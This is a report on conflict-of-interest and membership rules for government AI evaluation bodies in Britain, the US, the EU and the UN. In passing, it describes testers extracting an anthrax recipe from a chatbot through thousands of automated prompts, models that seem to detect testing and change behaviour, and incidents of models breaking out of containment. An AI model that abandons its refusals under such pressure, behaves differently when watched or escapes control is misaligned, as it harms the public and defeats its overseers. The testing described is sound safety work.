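# Membership and conflict-of-interest rules for government AI testing and evaluation panels

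## The bodies that test AI for governments

A government that wants to know what an advanced AI model can do may do the testing itself, or ask outsiders to test the model or give advice. Membership and conflict-of-interest rules are the laws, codes of conduct and contracts that govern who is chosen for this work. They determine what ties testers may have to the companies that build the models, which nationalities a testing body accepts, how many seats it has and who checks its results. The rules differ considerably between bodies, and some bodies publish very few of theirs.

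Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as one.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, some look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and others examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model.

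The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), followed one such test at Britain's AI Security Institute. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In a separate capability test, the institute's researchers gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and measured how much faster the models finished.

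Governments use the results in several ways. Most immediately, the testers tell the company what they found so that it can try to fix the problems. According to a British ministerial answer of March 2026, on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's tests exposed many weaknesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and others dealt with before release. The institute also passes its findings to departments that protect critical infrastructure. In the European Union, evaluations also have a legal use, because the law puts some models in a stricter class according to the risks they carry. The United States tests foreign models partly to learn how advanced its rivals are.

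Methods for evaluating AI are much less settled than those for crash-testing cars. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to show that results hold outside the test setting. Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour. Evaluators therefore have a lot of discretion over what to ask, how hard to push the model and what counts as a failure, which is one reason governments and companies argue about who the evaluators should be.

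### Four kinds of testing body

Some governments run testing offices with their own staff. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute later that year and took its present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The institute tests leading models before and after release, briefs British and allied governments and funds outside research. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

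The institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on companies to give it access. It says on its website that it has privileged access to the companies' approaches to development, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the top models.

In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American counterpart, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate the most advanced models and develop testing standards. The department placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reasons were political as well as administrative. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce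 Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation.

By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Both acronyms, CAISI and CAISSI, still appear on NIST's website. This report uses CAISI for the centre under either of its later names.

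Despite the new vocabulary, the tasks listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost the same as those listed in June 2025. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including one released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a testing laboratory.

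CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had begun to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

Members of an expert panel, by contrast, keep their ordinary jobs and advise a regulator, which makes the decisions. The main example is the European Union's Scientific Panel. Article 68 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, created it to support the Act's enforcement. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It helps develop evaluation methods, advises on which models belong in the stricter legal class, and assists national market authorities when they ask.

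The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks. The Act uses that term for risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have effects across the Union, for instance on public health, security or fundamental rights. An alert does not restrict the model, and the AI Office and the Commission decide what happens next. Even so, the panel has a stronger position than most advisers because it can raise a matter without being asked. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

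The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and the AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups.

Private evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen in the world. Some are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), known for its work on how capable models have become, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. Others are commercial. In September 2026, Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company.

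These evaluators currently work mostly at the invitation of the companies they assess. No law requires a developer to hire one, though the EU AI Act recommends it, and six American AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Governments can give evaluators a public role by contracting with them or licensing them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the United States, would license private assessors of AI developers as independent verification organisations.

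International panels are the furthest removed from hands-on testing. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess published research for all member states. They do not run evaluations for a regulator, and no company has to answer to them. But they influence what governments accept as established about AI risk, and disputes over seats can be as heated as in a national office.

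### Why membership is contested

Testing a frontier model takes much the same skills as building one, and people acquire those skills largely at the companies that build the models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the expertise will probably have had contact with the industry.

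The British institute's appointments support his point. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. She became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, its chief scientist and research director in mid-2026, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Testing bodies also draw on the same few people. For example, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, sits on both the EU's Scientific Panel and the British institute's advisory board.

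Future jobs matter as much as past ones. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many of its staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. An evaluator who plans to return to the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning shares. Even in good faith, a tester might give a former colleague's explanation the benefit of the doubt, or drop an awkward line of questioning a little early.

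A testing body as a whole can also have financial ties to AI companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and it has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders to judge. Developers hand over models before release, when a leak could help a competitor, and the findings may show how to carry out an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Members of the EU panel sign a declaration of confidentiality. When the public cannot read the results, it has to rely on what it knows about the people who produced them. Secret work can also be subject to national security rules. The institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but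 some posts require security vetting, and the two more common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain.

The central disagreement is whether a testing body can exclude people with conflicts of interest and still have enough expertise. Those who doubt it say qualified testers are scarce, so a strict rule might leave a panel of honest people who cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who works on evaluations, replied in effect that there are more qualified testers than it seems, because academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too.

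The EU panel is some evidence for her view. The Commission filled 60 seats under an independence requirement, mostly with people from universities. But advising on methods a few days a month is a different job from breaking a model's safeguards under a deadline, and the shortage of people without industry experience who can do the second may well be real.

### Conflicts, declarations, recusals and waivers

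A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a member's judgement, or give outsiders reason to think so. A member can therefore be fair and still have a conflict. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became chair of the British body in June 2023, had a clear conflict because he was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his staff would test.

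A declaration of interests is a member's written list of ties that might bear on the work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his investment firm Plural, his directorships and his wife's carbon-removal company, since the British code for board members of public bodies also covers close family. A declaration does not remove a conflict by itself, but it lets officials and the public see where one might exist.

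The department went further with Hogarth and required him to give up investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies at a price calculated as of June 2023, when he took the post, so that he gained nothing from later changes in their value. The price rule mattered because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

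Recusal means standing aside from one matter while keeping the seat. Hogarth stayed at Plural, but he agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, or in the institute's purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest in the supplier. Recusal suits a narrow conflict but works badly for a member with a tie to one of the three or four companies that a panel discusses at every meeting.

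A waiver is official permission to take part despite a known conflict of interest. For example, a panel may need a specialist in engineered viruses, and the best candidate may own shares in the company whose model is on the agenda. The appointing agency could decide that its need for her knowledge outweighs the risk of bias, and let her take part. Waivers let panels use rare expertise, but if an agency grants them freely, its conflict rule will soon have little effect.

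### The bodies compared

The table lists the published rules for one or two bodies of each kind. A body with a blank cell may still be subject to rules. For example, the general ethics laws for federal staff apply to CAISI's employees.

| Testing body | Size | Who appoints | Nationality rule | Rule on industry ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | | Commerce Department | | |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | More than 100 technical staff | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Technical posts open to almost all nationalities; other posts follow civil service rules; vetting for some | For the chair: declare interests, give up directly related investments, recuse |
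| Scientific Panel (European Union) | 60 members | European Commission | At most three nationals of any one country | Independence from AI providers; public declarations of interests |
| METR (private) | | METR itself | | Its own conflict-of-interest policy; no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations) | 40 members | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | At most two members of any one nationality | Members disclose conflicts of interest |

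## Current financial ties to AI companies

A government can handle a panel member's current financial ties to an AI company in three ways: disclosure, recusal, or a ban, which requires the member to end the tie or give up the seat.

Bans are the easiest to check, because officials only need to establish whether a contract exists, without guessing at anyone's motives. They also exclude the most people. Disclosure excludes almost nobody, but it achieves little unless someone reads the declarations and has the power to act on them. Recusal depends on somebody noticing that an agenda item affects the member's company, and the effect can be hard to see. For example, a member with shares in one AI company may profit when a panel is tough on a competitor.

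The European Union and the United States use all three tools but apply them to different ties. The EU bans members from holding jobs or contracts with AI companies during their terms and relies on disclosure for most other ties. US law lets many officials own shares in an AI company but makes it a crime for them to work on a matter that affects their investment.

### What Article 10 bans

The AI Act does not spell out what it means for members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of AI providers. The European Commission did so in March 2025, in Article 10 of its rules for setting up the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

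Under the first paragraph, members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. A professor on the panel speaks for herself, not her university, and cannot send a colleague in her place. The AI Act text on ai-act-law.eu also bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. These rules protect against employers telling members what to say, but they don't address the influence of shares a member owns.

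During their term, the second paragraph bars members from being employees of a provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's placement of that last clause makes its meaning unclear. It may explain why all such contracts are banned, or it may limit the ban to contracts that could sway a member's judgement.

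A ban on all contracts would lead to odd results. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI. The AI Act also defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. A university that releases a language model could therefore be a provider, and its professors employees of a provider, unless the Act's research exemption applied. Most of the panel's members work at universities, so the narrower reading is more practical, but it also lets the Commission decide that a particular paid contract is harmless.

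The European Commission used stricter wording when it invited applications in the summer of 2025. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes candidates who are employed by a provider or in a contractual relationship with one, either when they apply or during the term, and omits the regulation's qualifying words. Because a regulation outranks a call for applications, a candidate rejected over a trivial contract would have a reasonable complaint. Paid consultancy for an AI company would probably disqualify a candidate under either wording.

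The ban applies to members personally and, read literally, does not cover their employers' contracts. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the German members, co-founded Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. When an AI company hires an evaluator, the evaluator's staff do not usually have their own contracts with the company. The Commission can still treat an employer's contract as a conflict of interest, but it would have to rely on the member's declaration.

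Article 10 does not mention shares, research grants or free access to models. On the face of it, a member could own a million euros of stock in an AI company without breaking the second paragraph. These ties fall under the third paragraph, which requires members to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or that others could reasonably think compromises it. Members must also declare relevant circumstances of their close family members.

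Under the last two paragraphs, members must update their declarations before appointment and whenever their circumstances change, but need not renew them yearly. If a member breaks any of these rules, the AI Office may take "all appropriate measures", including dismissal.

### What members have to declare

A form attached to the call gives the detail that Article 10 leaves out. Applicants who do not complete the form cannot be given a seat.

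| Tie | What applicants declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal representation for an organisation with an interest in the panel's field | Past five years |
| Boards | Part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| Research support | Grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the applicant or their research institution | Past five years |
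| Shares | Holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its voting rights | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| Public positions | Expert opinions for an organisation in legal or regulatory proceedings, and posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion in the field | Past five years |
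| Close family | Interests that outsiders could see as undermining the applicant's independence | Not stated |
| Anything else | Any other element that could be seen the same way | Not stated |

The question about research is broad. If a professor takes "research entity" to mean her whole university, she has to report a grant from an AI company even if it went to another group there. The question doesn't name free access to models, but such access fits naturally under non-monetary support. It matters because a researcher who studies unreleased models needs the company's permission, which the company can withdraw. Early access also often comes with a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract, so an official who read the ban strictly could exclude a researcher who had never received any money.

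The share threshold is easier to apply, but applicants do not have to list a holding worth €9,000 under that question, and the form does not explain how to value shares in an unlisted company. Stakes in AI companies have risen in value so quickly that a holding that is small at the time of application could be large halfway through the term. A careful member would treat such a rise as a change of circumstances and update the declaration.

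Close family means a spouse or registered partner, children (including a spouse's children) and parents. It does not include siblings or unregistered live-in partners. If a member's husband works at an AI company, the ban does not apply, because the contract is his, but she has to declare his job and tell him that the Commission will publish it.

### What happens to a declaration

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission officials check each declaration against public information, such as the applicant's publications, and decide whether a conflict exists. If they find one, they can refuse the appointment or appoint the person with restrictions. The restrictions may bar a member from attending certain meetings, drafting an opinion, or discussing and voting on particular items.

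Recusal can also happen later, when the Commission assigns work. For each task, it may appoint a lead author, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. Under Article 7 of the regulation, it considers possible conflicts of interest when choosing them.

The panel's work can closely involve individual companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in autumn 2026 members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which the companies' models had broken out of containment, and what the companies had changed afterwards. A member who owned Anthropic shares would have had an obvious reason to avoid the Anthropic questions and a less obvious reason to avoid the OpenAI ones.

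The European Commission has published the experts' biographies and declarations of interest in a single file on the panel's web page, last updated on 5 November 2026. The Commission planned technical measures to keep the declarations out of search results, so they are harder to find by accident.

Publishing declarations of interest lets outsiders check the Commission's choices. For *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, went through the official declarations of a new EU food-safety panel. It complained that many members had worked on developing genetically engineered plants and that some had links to industry. People can disagree about whether developing such plants is a conflict of interest, but the declarations made that debate possible.

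The United Nations panel on AI gives outsiders less information. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest. However, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report named its donors but included no declarations by individual members. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

Article 12 of the EU regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish information including names, CVs, declarations and most opinions, but not officials' decisions about conflicts. A reader can therefore learn that a member holds a grant from an AI company without finding out whether the Commission restricted that member's work.

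### The American criminal statute

The main US rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It bars an executive branch employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of her spouse and minor children, of any organisation where she is a director or employee, and of any company with which she is negotiating for a job.

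The rule applies only to people who take part substantially in the work, which includes the person who designs the tests for a model evaluation but not a technician who keeps the computers running. The work must also be a "particular matter," meaning it focuses on specific people or on a small, identifiable group. Testing one company's model almost certainly qualifies, and a safety standard for the handful of companies that build frontier models probably does too, but a strategy for AI across the whole economy does not. Under the ethics regulations, the work must have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest.

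Prosecutors do not have to prove that the employee was biased or that the result was wrong, because the law aims to remove temptation before anyone gives in to it. The Supreme Court explained this reasoning in 1961, in a case about an earlier version of the law. A vice-president of an investment bank had advised the government part-time, without pay, on a contract for a power plant, and his bank was in line to arrange the financing. The Court ruled that the conflict alone was enough to release the government from the contract.

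An employee whose investment creates a conflict of interest can sell it or recuse herself. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed rules, also exempts some investments that it considers too small or remote to matter. Diversified mutual funds are exempt, so a tester can hold an ordinary pension fund that includes Microsoft. Small amounts of publicly traded shares are also exempt, with a limit long set at $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter. That exemption does not cover shares in private companies.

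Waivers come in two main kinds, with different legal standards. For an ordinary employee, the official who appointed her must decide in writing, in advance, that the interest is not substantial enough to affect her work, regardless of how valuable her expertise is. For a part-time expert on a federal advisory committee, the official can instead certify that the government's need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. The usual argument for leniency in AI testing is that experts are scarce. That argument can support a waiver for a part-time committee member who advises on tests, but it is not relevant to the standard for a full-time employee who carries them out.

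Section 208 covers money at stake in a particular decision, so it can miss a grant or consulting contract whose value does not depend on the result. A separate ethics regulation on impartiality covers more of these cases. If a company is a party to a matter, an employee who has a contract with it, or who consulted for it in the past year, should normally step aside when a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part. Breaking this regulation can lead to discipline but is not a crime in itself.

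### Who counts as a government employee

Section 208 applies in full to CAISI's own staff because they work for an agency of the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Section 208 would still apply to them there, because it covers the whole executive branch apart from the President and Vice President. It also applies to academics whom universities lend to CAISI under the government's staff-exchange law.

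The rule for outside advisers depends on how the government appoints them. A special government employee is an expert whom an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to these experts, but they can receive the more generous waiver if they sit on an advisory committee. They may also discuss general matters that affect their regular employer and the rest of its field alike, but this exemption does not cover shares they own in the employer.

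A representative member speaks for an interest such as the software industry or a trade union. The government neither expects representatives to be impartial nor treats them as its employees, so section 208 does not apply to them. An AI company executive could serve as a representative and keep a salary and stock options from the company.

Appointing people as representatives is honest as long as everyone knows whom they speak for. An agency misuses the category if it labels an independent expert a representative to avoid the ethics review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about this practice in 2004. Anyone judging a CAISI adviser's independence would therefore need to see the terms of appointment as well as the adviser's CV. Staff of a company that CAISI hires for testing are not government employees, and their contract sets most of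 the rules.

The EU places interest groups on the Advisory Forum instead of the Scientific Panel, which makes it harder to present a representative as a neutral expert. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views.

The two systems also differ in what the public can see. Most part-time US advisers file confidential financial reports, which the public usually cannot read. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, but the agency may remove some details. In the EU, the public can read the declaration but may never learn what officials decided about it.

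### The dispute over the EU panel

Before the Commission had written the panel's rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, urged it to appoint nobody with a conflict of interest. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, so it would be impossible to manage the resulting conflicts once those people were on the panel. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

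This is a direct challenge to the AI Act itself, which tells the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts.

Shrishak and Ryan's best argument is probably a legal one. They argued that companies will be able to overturn decisions that rely on the panel's advice if the panel is not objectively impartial. They cited a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice sided with the drug company D&A Pharma in a dispute over the impartiality of experts who had advised the European Medicines Agency. Objective impartiality means that outsiders have no legitimate reason to suspect bias, so a company can win without proving that any expert was biased. An AI company could therefore fund a researcher and later use the funding to attack a decision that the researcher had influenced.

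Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, took the opposite position to ICCL's a year later. Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He thought this need not be a problem if a "decent number" of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He particularly wanted independent evaluators with direct experience of testing models, and feared a panel of generalists far removed from the technology.

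ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, since the EU and its member states already fund excellent academics. Zenner reported hundreds of applications for the 60 seats, which gives ICCL some support, although he did not know how many applicants were both qualified and free of ties. But ICCL's letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top antitrust official at the US Justice Department, who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming increasingly rare in many fields. If that is true of AI, 60 neutral experts would be difficult to find. As a fallback, ICCL proposed considering conflicted experts for the Advisory Forum instead.

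The disagreement is partly about whether each member must be impartial or only the panel as a whole. Zenner's view works fairly well for votes. A formal alert about a model needs a majority of the panel (31 of the 60 members), so a few members with ties to a company could not block or force one by themselves.

It works less well for the panel's everyday work, because a rapporteur and two contributors may write most of an opinion. If one of those three has a grant from the company concerned, the impartiality of the other 57 members is little help. Zenner's "decent number" is also vague and would be hard for a court to apply.

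The Commission ended up between the two positions. It banned personal contracts, including the red-teaming contracts that Zenner was willing to accept, and left grants and shares to the judgement of its officials. This seems too lenient for shares. A researcher may need a grant to do the work that makes her useful to the panel, but she doesn't need to own stock in an AI company to understand its models, so the panel would lose no expertise if she sold it.

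These rules apply only to the panel. The Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a considerable stake in the AI market. Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke his appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

### One professor under both regimes

Suppose a computer science professor is an expert at breaking chatbots' safeguards. An AI company has given her university a €400,000 grant for her research. It also pays her €25,000, under a contract in her own name, to attack its next model before release. She once worked for the company, which has not gone public, and still has €150,000 of vested shares, which she owns outright.

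Under the EU panel's call for applications, a researcher with a red-teaming contract from an AI company has to end it before she applies, then list it on her form as recent work. She also has to declare a company grant, but it does not automatically rule her out if her university signed the agreement. Officials might well see a personal fellowship from the company as a contract with her.

She must also declare the shares, which are far above the €10,000 threshold. No rule clearly requires her to sell them. Shares from a former employer often come with a shareholders' agreement, which is a contract, but the Commission would be reading the ban too broadly if it relied on that.

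Officials would then consider the three ties together. They could reject her, or appoint her and keep her away from anything that concerns the company, such as questions about its safety incidents or a vote on an alert about one of its models. If the company were one of the few that the panel regularly discusses, the panel would lose a good deal under the second option, because she could not use her knowledge of the company's models, which would be the best reason to appoint her.

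Now suppose an American professor has the same ties, with the amounts in dollars, and CAISI wants to hire her full-time. The shares become the main problem. If she tested the company's models while she owned the shares, she would risk prosecution under section 208, and the small-holdings exemption would not apply because the company is private. An official would struggle to call $150,000 an insubstantial interest, so a waiver is unlikely. She would have to sell the shares or avoid working on the company's models.

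Under the impartiality rule, the red-teaming contract would normally keep her off panels testing the company's models for a year after it ended, unless the agency authorised her to take part. If she were only on leave from her university, the law would also count the university's financial interests as hers. A test of the company's model would probably have no direct effect on a grant the university already had, but a cautious ethics official might still ask her to step aside.

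CAISI could also ask the professor to join an advisory committee as a special government employee. The same criminal statute would apply to her, but an official could grant a waiver if the committee needed her skills. With the waiver, she could keep her shares and discuss the company's models, and the public could ask to see it.

Section 208 would not apply to her as a representative member, so she would not need a waiver and could keep the grant, the contract and the shares. But CAISI would have to appoint her to speak for an identifiable group, such as the AI industry, and could not honestly present her advice as that of an independent expert.

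## Former and future jobs at AI companies

A tester who has a contract with an AI company can end it, and officials can check that she has. The influence of a past job is harder to remove. If she spent three years building a company's models, she may still have friends there after selling her shares, and she may still think the way the company taught her to. The influence of a job she hopes to get is even harder to deal with, because there may be no record of it. She may be careful not to annoy the company without ever having spoken to it.

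According to *Revolving Doors*, a legal textbook chapter on Open Casebook, federal ethics law "aims to regulate what it cannot prohibit", meaning the pull of private employers on people in government. A government can require a recruit to sell her shares in her old employer, bar her from evaluating its products for a while, or refuse to hire her until some time has passed. When she leaves, it can limit what she does for her next employer. A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between working for a company and judging it, or the reverse.

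### The first year in government

The Office of Government Ethics' impartiality regulation, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), sets the American rule for recruits. For a year after they resign, a company's former employees, like its former consultants, should normally step aside from matters to which the company is a party.

The restriction on work involving a former employer applies only to matters with specific parties. A former Google researcher at CAISI would normally stay out of tests of Gemini, but she could immediately start work on a standard for all developers.

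Cutting every financial tie to a former employer doesn't shorten the one-year restriction. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, the US Department of Agriculture's guidance for its staff, gives the example of an employee who left a firm two months ago and moved his pension savings elsewhere. He still may not recommend the winner of a contract for which the firm is competing. An employee's reputation for honesty isn't considered either, so officials don't have to compare their colleagues' characters.

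An official can authorise the employee to take part anyway if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. The official may consider how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. In one of the regulation's examples, a recruit to the Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not investigate her old brokerage house for insider trading, but she might be allowed to review one of its routine filings.

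This exception could become the norm in a small testing office. If CAISI had only two people who could test a model's knowledge of biology, and one of them used to work for the company that built the model, an official would have a good reason to let her test it. The official doesn't have to put the permission in writing unless the employee asks, so outsiders might never learn about it.

Under the rules reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, an employee must wait two years to work on matters involving her old company if it gave her something worth more than $10,000 after learning that she might join the government. The two years start on the day she receives the payment, and she can get a waiver. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so the rule could apply to a researcher whose company, knowing she might join the government, lets her keep $50,000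 of shares that she would normally forfeit by leaving. The payment doesn't count if the company's written policy treats everyone who leaves equally well.

### The next job

Section 208 applies once an employee is negotiating for a job with a company. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, she must also step aside from matters that affect the company if she is looking for work there, even before negotiations begin.

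Under the Commerce Department (2026) guidance that covers CAISI's staff, sending a résumé counts as seeking employment, but asking for an application form does not. An employee no longer counts as seeking employment if two months pass and the company shows no interest. A tester who sends her résumé to OpenAI should therefore stop work on OpenAI's models that day, and she can return to them two months later if she hears nothing.

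Rules that take effect when a panel member applies for a job have a weakness, because she chooses when to apply. She can finish testing a company's model, wait for the results to go to the company, and apply the following week. Until then, the rules don't apply to her, even if she already hopes to work there.

According to the regulation on leaving government, on CustomsMobile, a former employee may work for any employer, including an AI company, but the restrictions limit her contact with the government on that employer's behalf. The table shows how long the restrictions last for departing employees and for recruits. The limits on departing employees come from the Commerce Department's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026).

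| Person | Restriction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit from a company | Normally no work on matters to which the company is a party | One year from resignation |
| Recruit who received a special payment above $10,000 | No work on matters to which the company is a party | Two years from the payment |
| Anyone leaving government | May not represent others to the government on a specific matter she worked on | As long as the matter lasts |
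| Anyone leaving government | The same, for specific matters under her responsibility in her last year | Two years |
| Senior employee leaving | May not represent others before her old agency on any matter | One year |

Violating the restrictions on former employees can lead to up to five years in prison, but the restrictions cover only communications and appearances meant to influence officials. Former employees may legally give advice behind the scenes as long as they do not reveal protected information. A CAISI tester could join an AI company and help it prepare for CAISI's next test on her first day, provided she relied on her general skills and stayed out of meetings with officials.

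The one-year ban on contact with the old agency applies to "senior" employees, whose base salaries start at $197,220. Many of the people who run tests probably earn less, so they would have no general cooling-off period. For most senior staff, the ban also covers only their own agency. The Commerce Department treats NIST, CAISI's parent, as separate from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. A former CAISI manager could therefore lobby that bureau for an AI company immediately, unless she had worked on the matter herself or supervised it.

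The ban that lasts as long as the matter may end within weeks if the matter is a test of one model. If the company releases a successor six months later, the former tester could argue that testing it is a new matter.

Congress has set a stricter rule for former senior employees who help foreign governments. For a year after leaving government, they may not advise a foreign government on how to influence American officials, even privately. A similar rule for advising AI developers would close the biggest gap and still let people change jobs.

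### British and European periods

Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants, so the civil service's Business Appointment Rules apply to them. These rules require approval for some outside jobs instead of imposing a fixed ban. Senior civil servants must ask for approval for two years after they leave. More junior staff normally have to ask for one year, and only if their work was connected to the new employer in certain ways, such as through official dealings with it. The department can approve a job on conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but breaking those conditions carries no criminal penalty.

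Incoming civil servants must declare relevant interests and avoid conflicts, but no standard rule requires them to recuse themselves from a former employer's business for a year. Managers decide who works on what. The government required Ian Hogarth to sell shares, but that condition applied to him as chair. A team leader who arrived from Google DeepMind could therefore face a stricter or looser limit than an American counterpart, depending on her manager.

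The EU's Scientific Panel has no cooling-off period before or after a member's term, because Article 10 bans employment only during the term. A researcher could leave an AI company shortly before applying, serve two years and return to the company, if the Commission's officials were satisfied with her declaration.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but replaced him within days.

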